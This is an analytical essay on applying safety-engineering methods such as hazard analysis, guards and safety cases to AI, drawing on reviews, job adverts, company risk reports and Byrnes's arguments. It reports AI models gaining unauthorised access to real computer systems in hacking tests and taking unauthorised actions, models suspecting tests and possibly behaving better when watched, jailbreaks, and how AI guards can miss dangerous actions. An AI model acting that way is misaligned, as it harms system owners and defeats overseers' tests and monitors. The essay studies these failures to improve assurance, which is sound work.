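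The best evidence against a deep separation between AI safety and older work on the safety of technology is a review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched for research on safe, robust or aligned AI, screened 2,783 papers and kept 383. The terms in the titles and abstracts formed four clusters. One covered human and social concerns such as trust and accountability. They compare the other three to existing fields: the control of learning agents under constraints to control theory, the accuracy of classifiers on noisy data to reliability engineering, and defence against deliberate attacks to cybersecurity. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the older work.

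This shows that the two fields have similar problems, but not that their members read each other's work or use the same methods. The comparison with reliability engineering is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a reliable part can still contribute to an accident. The most common risk in the 383 papers was noise and outliers in data, and a classifier that handles noise well may still be unsafe in a particular hospital or car.

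Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review excluded work specific to one application, which is what a safety engineer usually produces. It also left out web forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the work on advanced AI first appears. The search ended in November 2023. The review is a good guide to the journals and conferences, but a weaker guide to the community from which AI companies recruit their safety staff.

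### The dispute over the word "safety"

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition fits a field staffed by researchers better than calling it a branch of safety engineering, a description they reject. They argue that the only thing that description could add to their definition is a requirement to use safety engineering's methods. This would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, philosophical work on what alignment means, and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them, all of which aim to reduce harm.

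They accept that much technical work would qualify. For example, studies of how a badly specified reward causes an AI system to behave in unintended ways are a form of hazard analysis.

Their argument works for the philosophical research but less well for licensing, because safety engineering can include some governance, such as the licences and inspections under the 1852 steamboat law or the regulators in Leveson's model. The argument is also about what should count as AI safety research, so it leaves open whom a company should hire to make a particular AI system safe.

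Fearnley and Habli, two researchers at York, take a historical approach in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They start from a common engineering definition, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that "safety" in AI has widened to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and milder harms, such as damage to a user's emotional wellbeing.

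Fearnley and Habli don't say whether a wider concept of safety is good or bad overall. It encourages companies to look for harms that engineers used to ignore, and forces anyone writing a safety case to say which harms it covers. But it also causes disputes. After the British government's 2023 AI summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

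Fearnley and Habli's history seems to conflict with the former research director's account of 2015. They describe an engineering concept that expanded to include existential risk, while the director describes people who began with existential risk and expanded their label to include car crashes. Both accounts could be right if AI safety took the word "safety" from engineering but most of its early members from elsewhere. Either way, "safety" in a job title is now a poor guide to what the job involves.

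### The engineers that AI safety wanted

In 2021 Andy Jones, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, argued that its safety work was short of engineers and that several other organisations felt the same. He meant software engineers, not people like those at the refinery.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released the year before, was capable enough for researchers to run experiments on some of the problems they had previously only predicted for later systems. The experiments needed custom software, sometimes millions of lines of it. Jones's test for applicants was whether they could add a feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, within a few weeks. Useful specialities included security, data and numerical computing. Anthropic made no firm distinction between researchers and engineers, and Jones pointed out that the first two authors of the GPT-3 paper were engineers.

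A programmer who has never heard of a hazard analysis could pass this test, and most of the furnace's engineers would fail it. Jones's engineers build working systems, but mostly as instruments for producing new knowledge. Their work is more like building a wind tunnel than deciding whether an aeroplane is fit to carry passengers. Hiring more of them improves AI safety's research but doesn't make the field an engineering practice.

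### Research taste and references

MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said the most essential skill, and the hardest to develop, was research taste, the ability to pick questions and approaches that turn out to be worth pursuing.

Organisations also lacked senior people to supervise newcomers, so they preferred applicants who needed little supervision. They most trusted their own experience of working with an applicant, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they knew, over credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references helped little because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close guidance.

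Research taste and judgement about hazards both seem to be partly tacit, and employers in both fields rely on experience because exams can't test for them. But the two skills develop from different feedback. A researcher may find out within months that an idea doesn't work, whereas safety engineers get little feedback on rare disasters, so being good at one is little evidence of being good at the other.

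MATS also found something closer to an engineering practice inside frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models. These companies separate safety research from production work, in which engineers put safety measures into the models that customers use. A change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. This work requires years of industry experience, and people can't learn it outside these companies. The companies mostly fill these jobs with their own software engineers, who already know the systems.

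Frontier developers employ practitioners for safety, but mostly from the software industry rather than aviation or nuclear power. MATS expected research taste to become even more important. Employers at the time mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. Most of the technical organisations thought that people who could start new lines of research would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experimental work.

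MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and describes the results as a synthesis of impressions. Because it trains researchers, it had reason to ask mainly about the skills it teaches. An employer who had never considered hiring a safety engineer would be unlikely to mention lacking one.

### Job advertisements

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco advertised for a research scientist to experiment on language models and turn the results into "publishable research". In its *Research Engineer* advertisement, reposted on a job board, CAIS generally required a paper at a leading machine learning conference or important research at a leading AI company. Journal articles usually counted for less, so years of publishing in *Safety Science* might not have helped an applicant much.

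Some companies hire for safety without requiring any background in it. In its 2026 job advert for *Researcher Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI required an understanding of research on frontier models but no earlier work on safety or alignment. The duties included using real failures to prevent similar incidents and spotting behaviour that might precede worse problems. Airlines and refineries do similar work when they study near misses, but OpenAI didn't ask for experience of doing it in those industries.

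OpenAI also has a team called Safety Engineering, which builds tools for making its models safe to use. In its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering*, OpenAI asked for at least five years at technology companies and experience with JavaScript, a language such as Python, and databases. The engineer would build internal software for tasks such as reviewing cases where a model had failed, including in sensitive areas like mental health. The advertisement didn't mention hazard analysis, safety standards or experience in a dangerous industry.

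The exception was OpenAI's *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics*, a job advertised online in October 2026. The work included hazard analyses, failure mode and effects analysis, and safety cases, all of which the refinery's engineers would recognise. OpenAI preferred candidates who knew standards such as IEC 61508 and were familiar with safety-critical technologies, including aerospace, cars and medical devices. The advertisement did not mention nuclear power or chemical plants. The salary started at $381,000, about three and a half times the median for American safety engineers, although this was a senior post in an expensive city.

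Standards already exist for preventing robots from crushing people's hands, so OpenAI could describe the job in the usual terms of safety engineering. That is harder to do for a job involving language models. The advertisement shows that at least one frontier developer knows what safety engineers do and will pay well for one. But these are only five advertisements from two organisations, and companies sometimes hire people with experience they didn't ask for.

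## The argument for applying established safety engineering to AI

In 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on Twitter that AI would turn out well if people adopted the safety practices common in other engineering fields. Achiam shared the worry that AI could wipe out humanity, but thought most people with that worry had made "one of the dumbest mistakes" imaginable by rejecting those practices wholesale. In 2022 Achiam described the work that was needed: hundreds of pages setting out, for each use of an AI system, how it should behave and how much error is acceptable. The field had to write this specification "even if it's like pulling teeth". Both remarks appear in Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, which disagrees with them. (Achiam has since left OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior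 execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).)

A systems safety engineer made a similar complaint in 2026 to the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. The engineer, who had written safety cases, attended investigations at accident sites and worked on autonomous machines, asked why safety engineers had so little part in AI safety. Perhaps their methods don't scale to the problem, or they have explained those methods badly, or people in AI still think of safety as testing what a model can do.

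The argument behind these complaints has four premises. The first is that AI harms people through whole systems, which include staff, customers and incentives as well as software. The second is that other industries have methods for making such systems safe. The third is that AI companies could use those methods today, and the fourth is that frontier developers mostly don't. If all four are true, frontier developers should start using these methods and hire people who know how to apply them.

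### Where the harm comes from

*Unsafe at any AUC* describes a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past care as a measure of illness. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed this problem. As in the English reactor accident, no part of the system had to fail for this to happen.

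Faulty sensors and a badly designed automatic system brought down two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts that the US House of Representatives also blamed factors further from the software: pressure to compete with Airbus, wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, a culture of concealment and Boeing's influence over its own regulator.

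AI companies now describe some of their own accidents in similar terms. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a set-up mistake in an outside firm's test environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security.

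However, Anthropic also blamed the models, identifying two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Refinery engineers never have to consider what a gas valve might do with an opening they overlooked, because a valve has no aims. In a fourth incident, the access was intentional. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

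The first premise is correct but incomplete, because a single component can contribute much more to an AI accident than to a refinery accident. A better test environment would probably have prevented the first three incidents, but the fourth depended more on the model's own behavior.

*Unsafe at any AUC* takes the premise further and rejects the idea of risk "from AI", especially from future systems, as a distraction from harms in real settings. That doesn't follow, because a system that includes people, incentives and a very capable model could also cause a catastrophe. The engineer who wrote to the effective altruists took the opposite view, that anyone worried about extinction should care a great deal about who can halt a release today and what evidence they need to see first.

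### What the methods require

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have spent decades on critical systems such as flight controls, and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, break the traditional process into eight steps. For an autopilot, they would go roughly like this:

1. Describe the environment, including the aeroplane, the weather, and the sensors and how often they fail.
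2. State what the autopilot must do, such as hold the altitude within a certain range.
3. Look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
4. Set safety requirements, such as a maximum failure rate and a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that these requirements deal with all the hazards, including new ones that the protections create.
6. Specify how the autopilot will work.
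7. Verify that the specification and the finished autopilot meet the requirements.
8. Write a safety case, which Bloomfield and Rushby call an assurance case, to help someone decide whether the aeroplane may enter service.

They report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though engineers rely on fairly elementary tools such as testing and code reviews. Investigators have traced all the failures to requirements that did not deal with the hazards, often because of mistakes earlier in the process. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had not dealt with the possibility that a single sensor would fail. This suggests that knowing what to put in Achiam's specification would be harder than writing its hundreds of pages.

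The required level of safety is also far higher than for ordinary software. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. They treat confidence in that figure separately. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. They think companies can't reach this level by trying harder at what they already do, because critical systems need different methods.

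Hardly anyone has tested whether these methods prevent accidents, so aviation's good record may have other causes. Bloomfield and Rushby also helped create the methods they describe.

But an AI company has to use some method, and its usual ones are mostly benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into behaving badly. These have a much shorter record than the methods of established safety engineering. A sensible company would borrow the older methods without assuming they are enough.

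### Applying the methods to a language model

Byrnes doubts that anyone could write Achiam's specification for an AI capable of founding and running a company. Bloomfield and Rushby think the traditional process is hard to apply even to existing models. Nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, so its workings are hard to specify or verify. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build into their products, also doesn't know what those products will be. It can't easily describe the environment, list the hazards or set the requirements as a result. These problems affect the first seven steps, which the safety case depends on.

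In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque models an intractable problem and argue that the company should try to prove the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. In this approach, engineers treat the model as an untrusted black box and surround it with simpler "guards" that check its outputs and block dangerous ones. A guard can work even if engineers don't understand much about the system it guards. For example, reactor operators keep a core within safe limits with a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity.

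In the hacking tests, for example, the hazard is that a model without its safeguards has a route to other people's computers. One safety requirement might be that no single configuration mistake can open such a route. To meet it, engineers could add a second block on outgoing traffic, outside the contractor's environment, and test it before each run. They wouldn't need to know why a model might attack a real company, or to define good behaviour for every situation.

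Designing a protection is easy after reading about the accident, but a team doing a hazard analysis of a hacking test would ask early on whether the model can reach the internet. Blocking internet access would not have helped the UK AI Security Institute, which wanted its model online.

Guards are much harder to build for a model that writes software or answers letters, because people often can't define a correct result in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the guard may then have to be another AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something dangerous in 1 task out of 10,000 and its guard misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If the guard's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, one dangerous action gets through per million tasks. If the guard is a similar model that tends to make the same mistakes, it might miss half of the dangerous actions, and 50 would get through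 per million tasks. Two furnace valves on the same gas line have a similar problem, because dirt in the gas can make both fail. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards that differ from the main system, but they admit that it is very difficult to measure how much this helps.

Other methods are easier to borrow. *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem*, a 2022 post by someone slightly familiar with oil and gas safety, describes "management of change", in which people from several disciplines look for hazards before a plant replaces a piece of equipment. The new equipment might be too heavy, for instance, or block an escape route. An AI company could hold a similar review before it trains a model on new data. Anthropic already does something a little like this in its written risk assessments. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz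 (2026), the company's alignment risk assessment for a model released in November 2026 was an update to the previous one.

The 2022 post acknowledges that the tools might suit fairly predictable AI systems better than powerful ones that pursue goals. It also states its assumption that accidents will start small and get worse slowly enough for people to learn from them. If the first serious accident is instead a catastrophe with no recovery, most of what refineries know about learning from near misses will be useless.

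Some readers of Byrnes's post defended more limited uses. One suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. Another pointed out that with Leveson's methods, engineers specify the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, rather than everything a system does. This seems a good reply to the complaint that Achiam's specification would never end. A refinery's engineers can specify what must never happen, such as burners firing with no oil in the tubes, without listing everything operators may do. However, someone still has to think of those outcomes beforehand, and that was what went wrong at Martinez.

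The third premise is therefore partly true. Companies can already apply these methods to test environments, permissions, monitoring and other things around a model, but are much less able to apply them to the model itself.

### What frontier developers already do

Bloomfield and Rushby examined AI safety frameworks from companies and governments and found no mention of guards, or of designing a system so that one part compensates for weakness in another. The frameworks relied on methods such as red-teaming to find problems and on further training to fix them. Bloomfield and Rushby compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse. The engineer who wrote to the effective altruists had talked to some AI organisations and found them seriously sceptical that systems safety had much to offer.

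More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of frontier developers, agreed on research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They noted that audits of system safety and organisational safety were uncommon in AI. They also thought existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. This supports the case for practice, since more research wouldn't help a company that ignores what is already known.

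Practice has improved since Bloomfield and Rushby wrote. In early 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, ran a pilot assessment of what AI agents might do inside the companies that develop them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. METR (2026) later argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. A safety engineer would probably agree, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it.

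Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for regular risk reports, with rules on their contents and external review. Anthropic published the first in February 2026. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed in August and looks much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment builds an argument from eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop most kinds of catastrophic harm. It also lists ways the analysis could be wrong.

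This table compares the report's treatment of misalignment with what Bloomfield and Rushby expect for a critical system such as an aircraft's flight controls:

| | Flight controls | Anthropic's August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| System | A function in a particular aircraft, with trained pilots | Mainly two general-purpose models, one of them unreleased |
| Tolerable risk | Often a number, such as one failure in a billion hours | An overall rating in words, such as "low" |
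| Protections | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | Monitoring, code reviews, sealed-off environments and filters that block some actions |
| Confidence | Stated separately, for example as 95 per cent | Words such as "somewhat unlikely", with a list of limitations |
| Outside challenge | Independent checks, then a decision on whether the aircraft may fly | A review by METR, and one by Anthropic's own model Claude |

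The lack of numbers is understandable, because nobody has a defensible rate for catastrophic misalignment, and a made-up figure would be worse than a word like "low". But a reader can't compare "low" with any limit, and two people may mean very different things by it.

An experienced assessor would probably spend more time on how the claims fit together. Anthropic concludes that unnoticed, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and the results of alignment tests. Some of these support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on their own.

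Combining weak evidence into a stronger conclusion is legitimate if the pieces are independent. Suppose each of the four would miss a badly misaligned model one time in three (an invented figure). If they are independent, all four would miss it only 1 time in 81. But if a model could detect tests and behaved well only during them, both the tests and Anthropic's experience with earlier models might fail to reveal the problem. The chance of all four missing it could then be much closer to one in three. Anthropic lists this kind of awareness among the report's limitations. The Nimrod, which had flown safely for 30 years before its fatal accident, is another reason to be cautious about the argument from experience.

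Bloomfield and Rushby consider a safety case finished only when the people who wrote it cannot think of any new information that would change their conclusion. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low in February to low in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models, released in September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in the hacking tests. Anthropic deserves credit for changing the rating, but the change shows that the February argument was not secure by aviation's standards.

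Outside reviewers found problems too. METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research and development was very low. Anthropic later gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

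*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was less thorough. It relied on the report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But an independent assessor of a railway or a reactor should not need the operator's permission to publish criticism. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, to request external reviews. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested one of the August report.

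The August report also disclosed a failure that the furnace's engineers would recognize. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. A missing filter is a hidden failure, like a jammed shut-off valve. If Anthropic had sent a forbidden test question through every route to its models once a quarter, it should have found the gap within about three months. Technicians have tested valves this way for decades, and doing the same for filters requires no new science.

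At least one frontier developer now uses some safety engineering, publishing something close to a safety case and letting outsiders criticise it. But the methods are incomplete and new to frontier developers, and each company still largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

### Human extinction on a refinery's risk matrix

The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote for MIRI in December 2025 put AI on the kind of risk matrix that refineries use. A well-run refinery limits each source of danger to about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a death, which is close to the average American's annual risk of dying in a car crash. Crewed spaceflight is far more dangerous. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and the failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100.

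For AI, the engineer took human extinction as the worst credible outcome. The engineer put its likelihood at 5 to 10 per cent, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts, which varied with the wording of the question. This risk is so far off the usual risk matrix that the engineer had to draw a larger one. According to the essay, a mature industry facing such a risk would stop at once, and its most senior experts would work on nothing else until they had reduced it.

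The comparison has some obvious problems, and the engineer admits several of them. The refinery's limit is for one year and one source of danger, while the survey's figure is a total for the whole field. We can convert one into the other by assuming that the risk is spread evenly over a certain period. The yearly chance of extinction is then approximately:

| Period | If the total risk is 5% | If the total risk is 10% |
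|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 years | 1 in 600 | 1 in 300 |
| 100 years | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the total risk is 5 per cent over a century and five companies contribute equally, each is responsible for a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, the same probability that a refinery operator accepts.

The refinery accepts that probability for an accident that kills one person, whereas here about eight billion people would die. Even on these generous assumptions, each company would cause an expected 800,000 deaths a year. Refineries require much lower probabilities for accidents that could poison a nearby city. The essay's conclusion therefore still holds when the risk is converted to a yearly figure, but it depends on the severity of the outcome rather than the survey's high percentage.

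NASA is also a poor comparison because astronauts volunteer and know the danger. A yearly risk of 1 in 300 is close to what NASA accepts for one mission, but most people who would die in an AI catastrophe have not agreed to take that risk.

The essay's best comparison is with the Manhattan Project, because both figures are for total risk. Some of the project's scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, decided to leave if the chance was higher than 3 in a million. The survey's 5 per cent is about 17,000 times that. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a huge investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Both together would reduce the 5 per cent to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, and even the lower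 figure is about 17 times Compton's limit.

However, Compton's colleagues could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for AI, and the survey's 5 per cent is a summary of opinions. The respondents had no failure records to work from and didn't derive their answers from anything like a fault tree. The figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction.

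A lack of data doesn't necessarily help the AI companies. According to the essay, a company in a mature industry doesn't begin a potentially catastrophic operation unless it can show that the operation is safe enough. Under that rule, the 5 per cent figure hardly matters, because extinction is a credible outcome and nobody can show that its probability is tiny.

The rule can't apply to every imaginable danger, or engineers would never build anything. In the essay's example, refineries plan for an exploding reactor but not for a meteor. Whether the rule applies to extinction from AI therefore depends largely on whether that danger is more like the reactor or the meteor, and safety engineers disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby thought in October 2025 that existential threats were remote, because the technology was a long way from real intelligence. That judgement looks less plausible now, given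 METR's finding about the early warning threshold. But Bloomfield and Rushby also wrote that such threats require massive assurance even at low probability, which is close to the essay's position.

It is also unclear what companies would have to stop doing if they followed safety engineering practice. Anthropic's rating of "low" applies to existing models, while the essay is mainly about machines smarter than people. A plant manager might keep the present furnace running and still refuse to build a much larger one that nobody understood. By the same logic, companies could keep selling today's models without trying to build superintelligence. The engineer's recommendation is roughly to refrain from building superintelligence, preferably under an international agreement, until people know how to do it safely.

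Real refineries are less strict than the essay's main argument suggests. According to one of its own footnotes, companies usually try everything to avoid a shutdown, often including motivated reasoning. The essay is therefore good evidence of the standards safety engineers profess, but weaker evidence of what a company full of them would do.

The engineer also complained that no major AI company had published anything like a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work. Anthropic's ratings address only part of this complaint, because "low" might mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and Compton would have accepted only the second.

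### Hiring people who know the methods

An AI company could teach these methods to its own staff, who already understand the models. HAZOP and management of change are not hard to explain, but the judgement behind them seems to take years of experience, and that experience may not transfer from refineries to AI. The engineer who wrote to the effective altruists admitted that many safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is, and that some refuse to take AI risk seriously. The engineer thought that AI safety researchers sometimes respond to this by dismissing everything the profession knows.

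Few people know both safety engineering and AI well, so mixed teams are probably the most practical approach. They would also be cheap to try. At the starting salary OpenAI advertised for its robotics safety engineer, ten safety engineers would cost about $3.8 million a year. They could begin with test environments and untested filters, where their experience seems most likely to transfer, and the company would soon learn whether they found problems its own staff had missed.

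Their effect would also depend on how the company treated them. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that a company can't install a safety culture like an operating system. It cites experiments in which a team member assigned to disagree had little effect when the dissent wasn't genuine or colleagues saw it as a formality. Critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over decisions. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, a few knowledgeable engineers had repeatedly warned that launching in the cold was dangerous, but the launch went ahead.

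## The argument that AI is not yet understood well enough for safety engineering

Steven Byrnes is one of the people Achiam accused of rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. Byrnes agrees that those practices work, but argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that nobody can yet apply them to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). The practices require engineers to know things about a machine that nobody knows about AI.

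Byrnes, a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021, learned about the practices mostly by watching colleagues build guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Byrnes worked on early designs for other projects and doesn't claim to be an expert in high-reliability engineering.

### Four conditions

Byrnes's description of the practice comes down to four conditions:

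1. The engineers know what the device should do in every situation they care about.
2. They know the environment it will work in, including temperatures, loads and anybody trying to break it.
3. They understand the device well enough to calculate its performance from the properties of its parts, and the calculation predicts that it will work.
4. They test the device and compare the measurements with the calculation.

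The solar probe's sensor met all of them. Its engineers knew what it had to measure, how often, and how much noise and drift they could tolerate. The corona is harsh on electronics, but physicists can describe the heat and radiation there. The engineers could calculate how the parts would respond, and they ran thermal and radiation tests on the ground. The sensor worked the first time, even though they couldn't test it in the corona beforehand.

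Byrnes wants tests to produce plenty of data instead of just a pass or a fail. As an invented example, suppose the engineers calculate that the sensor's reading will drift by 2 units when hot, and the limit is 10. They then measure a drift of 3. The sensor passes easily, but the drift was 50% larger than they predicted, so the calculation leaves out something that might matter much more in the corona.

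The practice also requires careful assembly, staff who care about details even when nobody is watching, and an organisation that investigates near misses. These help much less if the engineers don't know what they are trying to build.

Suppose an investor tells an AGI to found and run a hugely successful company, as Jeff Bezos did. The investor wouldn't need the AGI if they could write down in advance everything it should do. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, for example, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one.

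| Condition | Solar probe sensor | AI that founds and runs a company |
|---|---|---|
| Known specification | One measurement, at set intervals, within set limits | Nobody knows what the right decision will be on a given day |
| Known environment | Heat, radiation, vacuum and the vibration of launch | A world that this AI and others like it may be changing radically |
| Model that predicts performance | A calculation from the parts up | Nobody can calculate the AI's decisions from its billions of learned numbers |
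| Tests compared with the model | Ground tests, checked against the calculation | Tests give results, but there is no calculation to check them against |

A human founder would fail the same conditions. Investors trust founders anyway, partly because people have long experience of human motives and partly because a bad founder usually ruins only a company. So something that fails the conditions may still be safe enough to use, but any trust in it needs another basis.

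### Why Byrnes still wants the engineering

Byrnes concludes that AGI developers can't use high-reliability engineering now but will have to eventually, because at some point AGIs will be spreading around the world, inventing new technologies and getting chances to entrench their own power irreversibly. Like the sensor in the corona, they will have to work the first time. Byrnes considers the practices the "bare minimum" for that, enough to make the task very difficult instead of hopeless.

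If the practices are necessary but not yet possible, research is needed to make them possible. Byrnes guesses that the specification and the tests would concern an AGI's motives or disposition rather than its individual actions, but admits to having no idea how to develop them. In Vincenti's terms, AGI is a radical design, and Byrnes wants researchers to supply the knowledge that engineers take for granted in a normal design.

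The argument's weak point is its assumption that the first attempt has to succeed. Mechanics made steam boilers much safer without a correct theory of explosions, because they could learn from hundreds of accidents. Engineers might do the same with AGI if people could survive and correct its first serious failures. Byrnes thinks people couldn't, because an AGI that had taken control would be unlikely to give it back.

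### A car on an indoor track

Byrnes doesn't trust tests alone because of distribution shift, the gap between test conditions and real use. In Byrnes's example, a car that engineers have tested only on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h might work 99.99 per cent of the time there, but 10 per cent of the time or never at high speed in cold rain.

If the car completes 30,000 laps of the track without a failure, the engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 lap in 10,000, because a car that failed on 1 lap in 10,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing them all (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05). Another million laps would make the engineers more confident about how the car performs on the track, but they would know no more about how it performs in the rain.

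Understanding the car does help, because the engineers can estimate its braking distance without leaving the track. The distance is roughly v²/2μg, where v is the speed, μ is the grip of the tyres and g is gravitational acceleration. Going from 10 to 100 km/h multiplies the distance by 100. If the wet road also halves the grip, the car needs about 200 times as far to stop, or nearly 100 metres instead of half a metre. The engineers still need tests in the wet, because the formula leaves out aquaplaning, in which a film of water lifts the tyres off the road.

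Byrnes calls a system "reliable" if it does a specific thing in a specific situation, and "robust" if it keeps doing it when the situation changes. Language models can be very reliable, but they sometimes go wrong in strange situations. Despite years of work, nobody has made one that people can't jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules).

Unlike most cars, an AI model may also notice that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, the translations showed signs 16 per cent of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark and under 1 per cent in real conversations. The translations can be wrong, so the figures are rough. But if a model behaves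 better when it suspects a test, good results partly reflect how it behaves in a situation that rarely arises in real use.

### Writing the specification anyway

The reader of Byrnes's post who recommended Leveson's methods gave the example of protecting a device from lightning. Engineers don't have to describe all of the device's behaviour; they only have to treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent. Another reader pointed out that the law already sets out many of the things the human Jeff Bezos may not do.

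Byrnes had anticipated this objection, arguing that a clever AI with a job to do will find loopholes in a list of prohibitions, however long, if it obeys only the letter of the list. If it obeys the spirit, the list may as well contain one item, "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys the spirit of one rule or of 300 pages of them.

The point about loopholes is strong, because lightning doesn't look for gaps in a list. The point about the spirit of the rules is less convincing, because well-meaning people disagree about what is bad. A well-meaning AI can learn from a long document which of two harms its developers would rather accept, though the document can't make the AI well-meaning.

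Companies already write documents of this kind. One reader, who broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI, wrote that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT is writing a giant specification of what the model should do when somebody asks for a bioweapon, wants medical advice or asks whether it is conscious. The specification grows as models become more capable. Another reader thought current models seemed relatively easy to align in this way.

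These documents are useful, but they don't serve the same function as the sensor's specification. The sensor's engineers can calculate from the design whether it will stay within its limits. An AI company trains a model to follow the document, then samples its behaviour to see how well the training worked. The training may not hold in situations outside the sample, which is again the problem of distribution shift. The reader who found current models easy to align also suggested that this might stop working if a company asks a capable model to design a more efficient successor and the successor doesn't reason in human language at all.

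Byrnes thinks people worried about extinction are wasting their time on such specifications. That seems too harsh, because when a model does something alarming, its developers need to have decided what it should have done instead.

### Narrow tasks and simple switches

The reader who wanted very high reliability on narrow tasks thought Byrnes was setting the standard too high, like someone who rejects vehicle safety engineering because it can't address every effect cars have on society. Byrnes replied with the example of the indoor track. Even a single car will crash in the rain if its engineers never prepared it for rain, so that objection doesn't depend on how cars affect society.

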